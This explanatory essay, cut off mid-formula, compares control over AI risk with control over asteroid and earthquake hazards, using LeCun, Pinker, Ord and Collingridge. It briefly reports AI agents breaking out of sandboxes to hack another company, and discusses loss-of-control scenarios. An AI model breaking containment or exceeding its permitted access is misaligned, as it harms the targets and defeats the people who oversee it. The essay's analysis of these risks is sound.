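# Can humans control AI risks in a way they cannot control natural disasters?

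## The argument that human-made risks are easier to control, and the main reply

A natural hazard is a process that starts without a human decision, such as an earthquake, an asteroid strike or a natural disease outbreak. A human-made (or anthropogenic) risk comes from something people make or do, such as nuclear weapons, greenhouse gases or artificial intelligence (AI). Worries about AI range from accidents involving AI agents to a loss of control. AI agents are systems that use software tools to carry out a task in many steps with little supervision. A loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that matter to them. Some researchers think this could end in human extinction. Others think this is fantasy, often arguing that AI, unlike an earthquake, is something people build.

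Written out, the reasoning goes like this:

1. People cause the risk from AI.
2. What people cause, they can refrain from causing.
3. So people can prevent the risk from AI, by refraining.
4. Nobody can prevent an earthquake by refraining from anything.
5. So people have a power over the risk from AI that they lack over earthquakes.

The best-known proponent of this view is Yann LeCun, a French computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist for years. In May 2024 he wrote on X that AI "is not some sort of natural phenomenon that will just emerge" and become dangerous, adding, "WE design it and WE build it" (reproduced in Benzinga, *Elon Musk Laughs As Meta's Chief AI Scientist*). At a press event in Paris a year earlier, he said that an advanced AI would still run in a data centre with an off switch, and that "if you realize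 it's not safe, you just don't build it" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*).

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker makes the same argument more briefly. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he grants that anyone can imagine a Doomsday Computer that is malevolent, always on and tamperproof, and advises, "Don't build one."

LeCun's remark reflects his view that AI safety is ordinary engineering. In a 2016 post, he wrote that an AI takeover would take "many stupid engineering mistakes" and no regard for safety, like building a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine, no brakes and no way to turn it off (quoted in Muehlhauser 2016, *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*). In an interview with TIME (*Yann LeCun*), he compared AI with the jet airliner, which took decades of fine tuning to become safe. He also proposed that engineers hard-wire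 objectives into the system so that, by construction, it cannot produce an output that breaks them.

The magazine's editors added a note to the airliner comparison, pointing out that the trial and error behind today's aviation safety killed thousands of passengers. This doesn't refute LeCun, but his analogy depends on failures staying local. The aviation industry could learn from each crash because investigators, manufacturers and the rest of the travelling public survived it. The two sides disagree in large part about whether AI failures will also stay local.

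LeCun has not changed his mind. After AI agents belonging to OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, in July 2026, he told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that such incidents were "totally preventable". He said the agents had done what their operators asked, and the sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed". In *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, 박 (2026) reported from Seoul that on 12 October 2026 LeCun argued against slowing AI development. He reasoned that AI advances gradually in many fields, so no system could suddenly appear and take over. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), addressed to a blogger who takes the extinction risk seriously, Pinker also stands by his judgement that most of the doom scenarios are "preposterous".

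LeCun may well be right that better sandboxes would have stopped the July break-in. If so, a preventable break-in still happened at one of the best-resourced AI companies in the world. The argument above supports only the claim that people can prevent such incidents, which doesn't mean that they will.

### How large a risk is, and how far people can control it

Discussions of natural and human-made risk often confuse how likely a harm is with how much anyone can do about it. The most cited numbers are estimates of likelihood by Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford. In *The Precipice* (2020), he estimates the total existential risk this century at about 1 in 6, where existential risk means the risk of human extinction or of some other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. He said in an interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020),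 that the natural part of this risk can't be much higher than about 1 in 10,000. If he is right, human-made risk is more than 1,600 times as large as natural risk.

AI accounts for more than half of Ord's total. He gives a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity within a hundred years and, if they do, a 20% chance that they lose control of their future. Multiplying the two gives 10%.

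Human-made risks could be a thousand times worse than natural ones and still be easier to control, so these figures don't refute LeCun. A driver speeding through fog runs a large risk but can end it by slowing down. Ord gives a supervolcanic eruption about a 1 in 200 chance per century, but humanity would probably survive one, so he puts the existential risk from such eruptions at about 1 in 10,000. Although that risk is small, nobody has a tested way to stop an eruption. Ord is even wary of trying, because when the starting risk is so low, a botched attempt could easily raise it.

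The natural figure has unusually good support, and the reason matters for the comparison with AI. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. Suppose natural causes had carried the same chance *r* of wiping the species out in each century. The chance of getting through all 2,000 centuries would then be (1 − *r*) multiplied by itself 2,000 times. For a risk of 1% per century that is

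0.99^2000 ≈ 0.0000000019,

or about 2 in a billion. Either humanity has been absurdly lucky or the natural risk is well below 1% a century.

If the natural extinction risk were 0.1% per century, humanity would have had about a 14% chance of surviving this long, which is low but not implausible. At 1 in 2,000, the upper limit Ord draws from the survival record, the chance is 37%, and at 1 in 10,000 it is 82%. The record therefore rules out a risk of 1% and is some evidence against 0.1%, but it does little to distinguish 1 in 2,000 from 1 in 10,000. The lower figure needs other evidence, and Ord also draws on how long other species last. Pinker, in a newspaper essay on doomsday thinking, says a typical mammal species survives for around a million years, which implies an average extinction risk of roughly 1 in 10,000 per century. Ord was more cautious in an earlier talk, *Will we cause our own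 extinction?* (2015), where he put the combined risk from all natural causes at under 1% a century and "probably less than 0.1%".

In the interview, Wiblin raised a well-known worry about this kind of inference, which is that only survivors can make it. If a thousand planets each faced a high risk, the inhabitants of the few that survived by luck would look back on a long record without catastrophe and wrongly conclude that they had been safe. Ord answers that when the risk is high, nearly everyone who asks the question will ask it early in their species' history, so the length of the human record is still informative. He concedes that the theory behind this is unsettled. He also excludes pandemics from the argument, because travel and trade may have raised that risk over time, and the calculation works only for risks that have not been growing.

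Humanity's survival so far doesn't show that human-made risks are low, because the record is too short. Nuclear weapons have existed since 1945. Even if they had carried a 50% chance of ending humanity every century, the odds of surviving until now would have been better than even, so a clean record of that length is compatible with almost any level of risk. For AI agents, the record is only a few years long. As Ord says in the interview, none of this shows that human-made risks are high.

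The 1 in 6 figure is therefore a judgement, and readers can reasonably give it less weight than the natural figure. Pinker complains that a probability attached to an unprecedented event is "essentially a readout of the assessor's subjective confidence." His complaint has a good deal of force against the 1 in 6 total but little against the ceiling on natural risk, which is based on counting the centuries humanity has survived.

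Ord's total already assumes that humanity will recognize these dangers and make serious efforts to reduce them. He thinks the risk would be about twice as high if humanity carried on as usual. By the time of *The Precipice revisited* (2024), he thought that the risk from climate change was falling, partly because of progress on carbon emissions, and that the risk of nuclear war had risen with Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Neither an invasion nor an energy policy changes the chance of a supervolcanic eruption. LeCun is right that human decisions change human-made risks, sometimes within a few years, but those decisions can raise the risks as well as lower them, and the people who want a risk to fall are often not the ones whose decisions affect it.

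### Why "people cause it" does not mean "someone can stop it"

The main reply is that although each person who contributes to a risk can choose to stop, there may be no person, company or government that can get all of them to stop. A bank run, for example, can spread through a town even though every depositor is free to leave their money in the bank. No single depositor can stop the run, and each has a good reason to join it because those who wait may get nothing.

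Bank runs also show that people can build institutions to control a risk that depositors could not control on their own. Governments that insure deposits remove the reason to run, and central banks can lend to a sound bank until the panic passes. So the reply to LeCun and Pinker should be modest. A risk that people cause may or may not be under anyone's control, depending on who would have to act and what would make them do it.

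A public exchange in September 2026 illustrates this ambiguity. The heads of several leading AI companies had called for slower development. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, replied that labs that want to slow down can do so without anyone's approval, according to Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible*. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, answered that the companies would at least need a waiver from competition law before they could agree to slow down together. Both can be right when rival developers are racing one another, because Sacks was talking about what each lab can do alone and Amodei about what they can do together.

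A second gap in the argument is that human origin gives people an extra chance to prevent a hazard, but not necessarily more power to control it once it has begun. A camper can choose not to light a fire in a dry forest. Once the trees are alight, though, firefighters face the same blaze they would have faced had lightning started it.

LeCun's advice begins "if you realize it's not safe", so it also depends on people recognising the danger. Muehlhauser, who used to run a research institute concerned with advanced AI, objected in 2016 that LeCun was arguing against a malevolent machine, when the researchers he had in mind were worried about something else. He quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who described a system that optimises a function of *n* variables when the objective its designers wrote down depends on only *k* of them. The system will often push the remaining variables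 to extreme values, because nothing in the objective penalises this. If people care about one of those variables, the result can be very bad even though nobody designed anything harmful. Pinker himself gives an example of this worry, in which an AI assigned to maintain the water level behind a dam might flood a town.

Pinker thinks such stories refute themselves because they need humans who are clever enough to build an all-powerful AI, yet foolish enough to put it in charge of everything before testing it. This is a fair criticism of the more elaborate scenarios, but as a general defence it relies on developers being careful, a point on which Pinker has since partly changed his view. *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险*, a Chinese news report from IT之家, reports that in his 2026 letter he admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become and did not expect AI companies to release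 products so recklessly. He still thinks the extinction risk is overblown, but he now asks for careful safety engineering with independent oversight and human control. This is a sensible programme, though quite different from "Don't build one", since it accepts that developers won't always restrain themselves.

### Collingridge's dilemma and Winner's runaway technology

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the classic account of this gap in time in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that while a technology is young, it is easy to change, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, the technology has become part of the economy, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was the dust that cars threw up from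 untarred roads.

A technology gets harder to change because everything around it adapts to it. Lead in petrol was one of Collingridge's main cases. Once refiners and engine makers had designed their products for leaded fuel, removing the lead meant altering the refineries and engines too. Nobody has to act badly for this to happen, since the sensible adjustments of thousands of people together make the technology hard to change. Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem, so he recommended keeping decisions easy to reverse, by favouring technologies whose faults show up quickly and cost little to correct.

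The dilemma shows that the simple argument and the reply apply to different stages of a technology. People have a chance to redesign every human-made technology, which they never had with the San Andreas fault. LeCun and Pinker describe that stage accurately, while the reply is about what happens later.

LeCun said in Paris that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking how to make a turbojet safe in 1930, before anybody had invented one. He meant this as reassurance, but it also illustrates the first half of Collingridge's dilemma, that it is hard to know how to control a technology before it is developed. The second half is more worrying, because by the time engineers have built the technology, many people may depend on it, which makes it harder to change.

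AI does not fit the dilemma perfectly, however. Collingridge's early regulators did not see the harm coming, whereas researchers warned about advanced AI long before anyone had built the systems they feared. Muehlhauser and LeCun were arguing about it in 2016, when both thought that any catastrophe was probably decades away. But the warnings lacked the kind of evidence that makes sceptics act, and disagreement can waste the years when a technology is still easy to change as thoroughly as ignorance can.

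Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, had asked a broader question in *Autonomous Technology* (1977): why do so many people feel that technology runs by itself? He thought it was because people make countless separate decisions whose combined result nobody chose, not because machines have a will of their own. A society that wants cars also soon finds that it needs highways, fuel depots and traffic police, and each of these looks less like a choice than a necessity. In time people may even adjust their goals to suit their tools, and say they wanted whatever the system does well.

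Critics call the stronger versions of this idea technological determinism, the view that technology dictates how a society develops, and they object that it treats choices as inevitable. Pinker thinks almost all of the variation in political repression comes from norms and institutions. If technology drove repression, he argues, free speech in the West should have shrunk as surveillance improved, but there were more executions for dissent when people wrote with quills, and today the most technologically advanced countries tend to be the freest. He recalls that in 1976 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum warned his class of graduate students not to work on automatic speech recognition, because government surveillance was its only conceivable use.

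The story supports Pinker about consequences, since speech recognition turned out to have many harmless uses. But it counts against him on whether people will refrain from building a technology, because a respected scientist asked researchers not to build this one and they built it anyway. His warning may have been mistaken, but nothing suggests that researchers would have been more likely to heed it if it had been right.

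Fatalism can also do practical harm. A developer who is sure that rivals will build a dangerous system anyway has a reason to build it first, and if enough developers think this way, they make the prediction true. But Pinker's own explanation makes control depend on norms and institutions, which vary by place and by risk. Some work well, while others are not enforced or are introduced years too late. Neither Pinker's optimism about free societies nor Winner's account of drift is enough to predict whether the norms and institutions for a particular risk will work.

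### What control consists of

Control is the ability to change a risk on purpose, and it takes three forms. Prevention stops a hazard from arising. Interruption stops or redirects a hazard that has already begun. Protection reduces the harm a hazard does without stopping it. For a house fire, safe wiring is prevention, a fire engine is interruption, and a fire door is protection.

The argument from human origin considers only prevention, so it understates how much control people have over natural disasters. A disaster is the harm that results when a hazard meets people and things that are exposed and vulnerable to it, and people can do a great deal about exposure and vulnerability even when they cannot control the hazard. Pinker makes this point in his doomsday essay with an example borrowed from the physicist David Deutsch. People must once have died of cold while lying on top of the materials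 for a fire. The weather killed them, but the deeper cause was that they did not know how to light one. Knowledge can make an uncontrollable hazard manageable, even if no one caused it.

The argument also makes human-made risks seem easier to control than they are, because prevention may fail. LeCun proposes an off switch in case it does. Interrupting harm is different from preventing it, so his proposal needs separate evidence that someone can reach the switch, will notice in time that they should use it, and will end the harm by doing so.

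Four questions, then, test how much control people have over a risk, whatever its origin.

Nobody knows whether any action would stop a supervolcano from erupting. Pinker mentions a NASA scheme to pump water into one and draw off the heat, but no one has tried it.

Whether a warning comes in time depends on lead time, the time between a usable warning and the harm. Ord says that if large amounts of magma began to move under Yellowstone, scientists would have very little idea whether an eruption was one year away or seventy, because they have never observed the run-up to one. Such a vague warning would be hard to use, even if it came early.

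Controlling a risk also depends on whether the people who must act will do so. A working remedy and a timely warning help little if those people gain from not using the remedy, or if each is waiting for the others to go first. Depositors in a bank run fail to stop it for this reason, and "just don't build it" doesn't address the problem.

Some harms continue after their cause has stopped. The driver in the fog can reduce the danger at once by slowing down, but the camper can't stop a forest fire by stamping out the match that started it. Once a harm like the fire has begun, people can no longer prevent it by refraining from the act that causes it. As with a natural hazard, they can only try to interrupt it and rely on whatever protection they arranged beforehand.

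## Asteroid strikes: a natural hazard that can now sometimes be prevented

Nobody knows how to stop a supervolcano, but on 26 September 2022 NASA changed an asteroid's orbit by crashing a spacecraft into it. Although the asteroid was harmless and the change was small, the test showed that people can have some control over a hazard they didn't cause if they find it early enough and have a spacecraft to send.

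### How much of the danger astronomers have found

A near-Earth asteroid is one whose orbit comes within about 45 million kilometres of Earth's. Astronomers found the first, Eros, in 1898. The European Space Agency's *40 000 near Earth asteroids discovered* reports that discoveries then came slowly until dedicated survey telescopes started work in the 1990s. By 1994, a handful of observers with small telescopes had found about 200 asteroids that cross Earth's orbit, according to Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro's *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions* (1994). A comet hit Jupiter that summer, and in 1998 the US Congress ordered NASA to search for every near-Earth asteroid more than 1 km across, which is large enough that an impact could cause a global catastrophe. Astronomers then knew of only about 20% of them (Astronomy, 2025).

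Astronomers now know of about 95% of near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) lists 874 of them, with an estimated 50 still to find. A much smaller share is known of those more than 140 metres across, which could devastate a region. NASA had found 11,373 and estimated that 14,000 remained, so about 45% were known. In February 2026 Kelly Fast, NASA's planetary defence officer, put the share nearer 40%, according to The Washington Times (2026). The total is an estimate, so a gap of that size isn't surprising. The *Newsletter May 2026* (2026) from ESA's NEO Coordination Centre gives 41,608 known near-Earth asteroids of all sizes.

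Finding an asteroid usually shows that it is not a threat, although it does not change the asteroid's path. NASA knows of no asteroid larger than 140 metres with a significant chance of hitting Earth in the next hundred years. This is reassuring about the largest asteroids, but less so about mid-sized ones, most of which astronomers have not found.

In 2005, Congress told NASA to find 90% of the asteroids over 140 metres by 2020, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General. To reach that target, NASA is relying mainly on NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope that can detect dark asteroids. The office's 2025 audit, *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy*, reports that funding constraints delayed the telescope's launch from 2026 to 2028 and helped raise its estimated cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion. The telescope then needs 10 to 12 years to finish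 the search, so NASA would meet the target about two decades late because of a lack of money.

### The DART test

In 2022, NASA's Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) tried out a kinetic impactor, a spacecraft that shifts an asteroid by hitting it. The target was Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres wide that orbits a larger one, Didymos. *NASA's asteroid-smashing DART spacecraft hit so hard* explains that the pair made a safe target because Didymos's gravity holds Dimorphos, so the impact could not send it towards Earth. Astronomers had also timed Dimorphos's orbit precisely beforehand, which made any change easy to measure.

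The pair dims slightly whenever one asteroid passes into the other's shadow, so astronomers could time the orbit from these dips without seeing the two asteroids separately. Using the dips and radar, Thomas, Naidu and colleagues (2023) found in *Orbital Period Change of Dimorphos Due to the DART Kinetic Impact* that the orbit had shortened by 33 minutes, give or take one, from 11 hours 55 minutes to 11 hours 22 minutes.

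DART's momentum alone would have shortened Dimorphos's orbital period by about 7 minutes. The rest of the 33-minute change came from rock that the impact blasted off the surface, which pushed Dimorphos the other way, much as exhaust pushes a rocket. Simulations before the impact had allowed for a change of over 40 minutes, although news reports often describe the result as far more than predicted. Engineers knew the debris might add a lot to the push, but not how much it would add on this particular asteroid.

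*Momentum Transfer from the DART Mission Kinetic Impact on Asteroid Dimorphos* (Cheng, Agrusa and colleagues, 2023) calculated that the impact slowed Dimorphos by 2.7 millimetres per second, or about 10 metres an hour. It estimated that Dimorphos received between 2.2 and 4.9 times the momentum DART brought. The range was wide because nobody had measured the asteroid's density, and a heavier asteroid takes more momentum to slow by the same amount. In March 2026, *Direct detection of an asteroid's heliocentric deflection* narrowed the estimate by using the motion of Dimorphos and the asteroid it orbits around the Sun. It put the multiplier at about 2.0 and found that Dimorphos was close to the lowest mass Cheng and colleagues had considered. DART had also slowed the pair's motion around the Sun by 11.7 micrometres per second. According to NASA, this was the first time a human-made object had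 measurably altered the path of a celestial body around the Sun.

In November 2026 ESA's spacecraft Hera arrived to inspect the damage. KSL's *New images reveal stadium-size crater left by humanity's first planetary defense test* describes a crater almost as large as Dimorphos. The asteroid used to keep one face towards Didymos, as the Moon does towards Earth, but now it tumbles. Hundreds of boulders circle the pair, and the Hera team can't yet tell whether DART knocked them loose. Hera is planned to measure Dimorphos's mass in December, which should show more precisely how well the push worked.

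Debris from an impact doesn't all fly straight back, so it can push an asteroid sideways. *High-Speed Boulders and the Debris Field in DART Ejecta* (2025) calculated that the boulders seen after DART's impact carried most of their momentum sideways, enough to tilt Dimorphos's orbit by a little under one degree. Engineers planning a real deflection would want to predict the direction of such a push as well as its size.

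### Why a small push is enough if it comes early

Earth travels its own diameter in about seven minutes. An asteroid can hit Earth only if the two arrive at nearly the same time at the point where their orbits cross, so a deflection only has to make the asteroid a few minutes early or late.

A push along the direction of travel does this by changing the length of the asteroid's year. For a roughly circular orbit, raising the speed by one part in a million enlarges the orbit by two parts in a million. By Kepler's third law, the square of the orbital period grows with the cube of the orbit's size, so the asteroid's year becomes three parts in a million longer. The asteroid falls further behind with every lap. After a lead time *t*, a change in speed Δ*v* has shifted it along its orbit by about

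shift ≈ 3 × Δ*v* × *t*.

To shift it by one Earth radius, 6,371 km, the push must therefore be about

Δ*v* ≈ 6,371 km / (3 × *t*).

Moving an asteroid by one Earth radius requires a push of about 7 centimetres per second with one year's warning, or about 7 millimetres per second with ten years' warning. At the 2.7 millimetres per second that DART achieved, moving a lone asteroid of Dimorphos's size that far would take about 25 years.

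This rule of thumb works poorly when the lead time is a year or less, because the asteroid may not complete even one orbit. *Understanding What it Takes to Divert Asteroids* (Lu, 2019) reports that some asteroids need roughly ten times as much of a push as others. Mission planners would also want a safety margin. Still, B612 Foundation's *The Effect of Warning Time on the Deflection of Earth-Impacting Asteroids*, which simulated 10,000 impactors, found that as little as ten years of warning can be enough.

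Even very weak methods can deflect an asteroid if they have enough time. *Painting Asteroids for Planetary Defense* (2021) estimates that changing the colour of an asteroid 50 metres wide could move it by about 1,000 km in 30 years.

### Asteroid 2024 YR4

A telescope in Chile first observed the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. By late January its estimated chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032 had passed 1%, the level at which the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) notifies governments and space agencies. The estimate peaked at 3.1% on 18 February 2025, according to Sky at Night Magazine's *Phew! 'City killer' asteroid won't hit our Moon after all*. Six days later the network announced that the asteroid posed no significant threat, according to IAWN's *2024 YR4*.

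Good forecasting often produces an estimated chance of impact that rises and then drops sharply, which can look like a mistake. Suppose astronomers know only that an asteroid will cross Earth's path somewhere along a line a million kilometres long. Earth covers about 1.3% of that line. If new observations halve the line and Earth is still on it, the chance of a hit doubles to about 2.5%, even though the asteroid's path hasn't changed. Further observations usually shrink the line until Earth is no longer on it, and the chance drops to almost nothing.

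There was still a 4% chance that the asteroid would hit the Moon instead. It had faded from view, and astronomers did not expect to see it again until 2028, but a team detected it with the James Webb Space Telescope in February 2026. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* reports that it will pass the Moon at a distance of more than 20,000 km.

If the odds had stayed near 3%, governments would have had to decide whether to wait for a better forecast, even though waiting would make the asteroid harder to deflect. By the rule of thumb, a push at the time of discovery, eight years ahead, needed to change the asteroid's speed by about 8 millimetres per second. By the end of 2028, the required change would have been about 17 millimetres per second. The Webb telescope measured 2024 YR4 at about 60 metres wide, so if it were as dense as Dimorphos, it would weigh only about a sixteenth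 as much, and a blow like DART's might have changed its speed by around 40 millimetres per second. By these estimates, governments could have waited, but the asteroid might have been denser or thrown off less debris, and somebody would have had to build and launch the spacecraft first. According to The Washington Times, space officials said in February 2026 that humanity still had no way to deflect a city-destroying asteroid.

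### Late comets and large asteroids

There would be far less warning of long-period comets, which fall towards the Sun from beyond the outermost planet. Sagan and Ostro put the warning time at a few months. The gas and dust around a comet also hide its solid core, which makes its path harder to predict. Sagan and Ostro thought comets might account for as much as a quarter of the serious impact hazard, and that civilisation probably could not afford a defence against the long-period ones.

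Size is the other limit. An asteroid ten times as wide as Dimorphos weighs about a thousand times as much, so DART's impact would change its speed by only a few thousandths of a millimetre per second. Even Bennu, which is about 500 metres wide, would be hard to move. *Assembled Kinetic Impactor for Deflecting Asteroids* (2020) calculates that one standard impactor, launched 25 years ahead, would shift it by about 225 km, less than 4% of Earth's radius. Leaving the rocket's final stage attached to add weight would shift it by about 400 km with only ten years' notice, which is still far too little. Many impactors together might move it far enough. For the largest asteroids, the usual proposal is a series of nuclear explosions near the surface, which nobody has tried.

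Luckily, astronomers have found nearly all of the largest asteroids, which are the hardest to move. Smaller ones are easier to push, but more of them could arrive with little warning.

### Could a defence against asteroids become a weapon?

Sagan and Ostro supported the surveys but opposed building deflection systems in advance. They argued that anyone who can push an asteroid away from a collision with Earth can also push a harmless one into Earth's path. This is harder, though not by orders of magnitude. They and their colleagues calculated that nuclear explosions totalling about 60 megatons could steer one known asteroid, 1991 OA, into Earth in 2070. Only about one of the large asteroids then known would pass close enough for this each century. With a nearly complete catalogue, however, an attacker might need only a few years to find a suitable one, so the surveys that make a defence possible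 would also help an attacker.

They put the chance of a civilisation-threatening impact in the next century at about 1 in 5,000. Since a large asteroid would probably come with decades of warning, they thought humanity would lose almost nothing by waiting until astronomers found one heading for Earth.

Sagan's concern applies much less to a spacecraft like DART than to nuclear explosives. An impact like DART's, ten years ahead, would move an asteroid the size of Dimorphos by about 2,600 km. An attacker would therefore need an asteroid already due to pass within that distance of Earth, and astronomers around the world would be watching it. The attacker would also have to aim the asteroid at Earth, while almost any miss is enough for a defender. Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* also rejects the concern. The advice to wait suits large asteroids better than small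 ones like 2024 YR4, which was discovered eight years before its possible impact.

Sagan and Ostro's argument does have merit for a nuclear system, though, and Ord makes it too in *The Precipice*. He thinks a self-inflicted asteroid impact is extremely unlikely but may still be a bigger risk than a natural one. If a deflection system removed the whole 1 in 5,000 risk but carried a 1 in 1,000 chance per century of catastrophic misuse, humanity would face five times the original danger. The surveys have since strengthened this argument. If astronomers have ruled out a strike this century by about 95% of the large asteroids, the remaining risk, leaving comets aside, is nearer 1 in 100,000, and a much smaller chance of misuse would outweigh the benefit of removing it.

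### The four questions applied to asteroids

The prospects are good on the first question, whether anything people can do would stop the harm from an asteroid. Asteroids follow laws of motion that physicists have understood for centuries, and they don't react to attempts to deflect them. If the first push is too weak, engineers can measure the result and try again. Success still depends on the asteroid's size, and nobody has yet deflected one that was on its way to Earth.

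Astronomers could give decades of warning before an impact by a large asteroid they already track, or a few months for a comet. People can get more warning by paying for telescopes, but they cannot buy more warning of every natural hazard.

Nobody earns money from an asteroid on a collision course, so no industry has a reason to oppose stopping it. The obstacles to action are mostly neglect and tight budgets, as the delayed telescope shows. A real deflection could still cause a dispute, because a push that is too weak may move the point of impact from one country to another, and the government that launched the spacecraft would have to answer for it.

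A successful deflection ends the danger from that encounter. If a large asteroid hit, dust would darken and cool much of the planet, causing harm long after the impact. Sagan and Ostro very roughly estimated 1.5 billion deaths, mostly from starvation and disease. Survival would then depend on protection such as stored food.

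## Earthquakes, natural and human-made

People cannot move a geological fault the way NASA deflected the asteroid Dimorphos, but they can cause earthquakes by pumping fluid into the ground or taking it out. Because earthquakes can have natural or human causes, they are a good test of whether people have more control over a hazard when they cause it.

### Why nobody can stop or predict a natural earthquake

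The slow movement of the Earth's plates strains the rock along a fault until friction can no longer hold it. The rock then slips, and part of the stored energy travels outwards as shaking. That energy grows with 10^(1.5 × magnitude), so each step of one on the magnitude scale means about 32 times as much. Haiti's earthquake of January 2010 had a magnitude of 7.0 and Chile's, about six weeks later, had a magnitude of 8.8. The Chilean earthquake therefore released

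10^(1.5 × 1.8) = 10^2.7 ≈ 500

times as much energy as the Haitian one.

People also could not let off the strain through small, harmless earthquakes, because it would take about half a million earthquakes of magnitude 5 to match the energy of Chile's.

Seismologists can estimate how often a fault produces large earthquakes, but they can't predict the day of the next one. Their best-known attempt to predict one was at Parkfield in California, where earthquakes of about magnitude 6 had come roughly every 22 years. In the 1980s, US government seismologists estimated a 95% chance of another by 1993. It came in 2004, and the many instruments around the fault recorded no clear sign of it beforehand.

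What seismologists can do is detect an earthquake that has already begun and warn people whom the shaking has not yet reached. The first waves to arrive, called P waves, travel through rock at about 6 km per second and usually do little damage. The S waves behind them shake the ground harder but cover only about 3.5 km per second. Sensors near the source pick up the P waves, a computer estimates the earthquake's size and position, and an alert goes out by radio or phone, which is far faster than either wave. The lead time in seconds is roughly

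distance in km / 3.5 − delay before the alert.

If the alert takes 6 seconds to go out, a city 100 km from the source gets about 23 seconds of warning and one 300 km away gets about 80. Mexico City benefits because many of its most dangerous earthquakes start far away, near the Pacific coast. Port-au-Prince, the capital of Haiti, was only about 30 km from the source of the 2010 earthquake, so even a good system would have given it less than three seconds. Half a minute is enough to brake a train or get under a table, but not to empty a block of flats, so most of the protection has to come from buildings that can already withstand the shaking.

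### Haiti and Chile in 2010

Chile's earthquake killed about 525 people, more than a hundred of them in the tsunami that followed. Nobody knows how many died in Haiti. The government put the toll at 316,000. A draft report for the US aid agency estimated between 46,000 and 85,000, according to Boston Haitian Reporter's *Report questions official Haiti quake death toll*, though the draft had inconsistencies of its own.

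Daniell, Khazai and Wenzel (2013), in *Uncovering the 2010 Haiti earthquake death toll*, used building damage to try to settle the dispute. Engineers had inspected about 400,000 buildings and marked 80,000 for reconstruction, while the government's damage figures implied that about 137,000 needed it. Daniell and his colleagues scaled down an earlier official death toll to match the engineers' lower count, then combined the result with other estimates, using their judgement to weight each one. They estimated about 137,000 deaths, coincidentally the same as the government's figure for buildings, with a range from 122,000 to 167,000. The dispute makes little difference to the comparison with Chile, since even 46,000 deaths would be nearly 90 times Chile's toll.

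Buildings explain much of the gap. Daniell and colleagues report that collapsing buildings cause nearly all the deaths in earthquakes that kill more than 1,000 people, when no tsunami, fire or landslide follows. Haiti barely enforced its building codes, and even luxury hotels and the headquarters of the United Nations mission were badly built and collapsed. Chile has had earthquake rules for buildings since the 1930s and has tightened them after later disasters. Chilean law also makes a building's first owner liable for structural failures for ten years, which gives developers a reason to follow the rules. The timing should have favoured Haiti, because its earthquake struck just before five in the afternoon, when many people were outdoors, while Chile's struck in the middle of the night.

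The death tolls in Haiti and Chile are harder to compare than the 500-fold difference in energy suggests. Haiti's earthquake was shallow and close to a crowded capital, whereas Chile's spread its energy along hundreds of kilometres of fault, much of it offshore. Chile was also much richer and had far more recent experience of large earthquakes. Port-au-Prince had not had a destructive one since 1770, so several generations of Haitians had built there without seeing what an earthquake could do. Building codes therefore explain only part of the difference in deaths, but without sound buildings Chile's toll would surely have been many times higher.

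### The argument that no disaster is natural

Jean-Jacques Rousseau had made a similar point two and a half centuries earlier about Lisbon, which an earthquake, a tsunami and fires destroyed in 1755. After Voltaire wrote a poem treating the disaster as evidence against a benevolent Providence, Rousseau replied in a letter of August 1756 that nature had not gathered 20,000 houses of six or seven storeys there. He argued that far fewer people would have died if they had lived more spread out and in lighter houses.

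The geographers Phil O'Keefe, Ken Westgate and Ben Wisner turned this idea into a research programme in *Taking the Naturalness out of Natural Disasters* (1976). They observed that disasters had become more frequent over the previous fifty years, although neither geology nor climate had changed enough to explain the increase. They concluded that disasters were more frequent because more people had become vulnerable, especially in poor countries. Better reporting probably accounts for part of the rise, but their general view prevailed. Kelman and Golding call it the "standard mantra" in *Unnatural hazards*, and many researchers now avoid the phrase "natural disaster".

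But the argument can understate the hazard. Japan has strict building codes, sea walls, regular drills and one of the best warning systems in the world, yet the magnitude 9 earthquake of March 2011 left more than 18,000 people dead or missing, most of them because of the tsunami. Better precautions might have saved many of them, but the existing ones had been good enough for smaller earthquakes. How much protection people need depends on the size of the hazard, which they don't choose.

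No one person could have removed Haiti's vulnerability to earthquakes. A family in Port-au-Prince that built with poor concrete may have had no money for anything better, and the government had little capacity to inspect the work.

### Oklahoma's wastewater earthquakes

From the 1980s to 2008, Oklahoma had an average of 1.6 earthquakes a year of magnitude 3 or more, according to *Patterns of Induced Seismicity in Central and Northwest Oklahoma*. In 2015 it had about 900. The oil industry caused most of the increase by disposing of salty water underground. The Seismological Society of America's *Plugged Wells and Reduced Injection Lower Induced Earthquake Rates in Oklahoma* (2024) explains that companies brought up about ten gallons of water with every gallon of oil and poured the water into the Arbuckle, a deep layer of porous rock. The Arbuckle was cheap to use and took in water easily,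 but it lay directly on top of older, harder rock that contained faults.

A fault stays locked as long as friction can resist the force pushing its two sides past each other. In the usual model it slips when

τ > μ × (σ − *p*),

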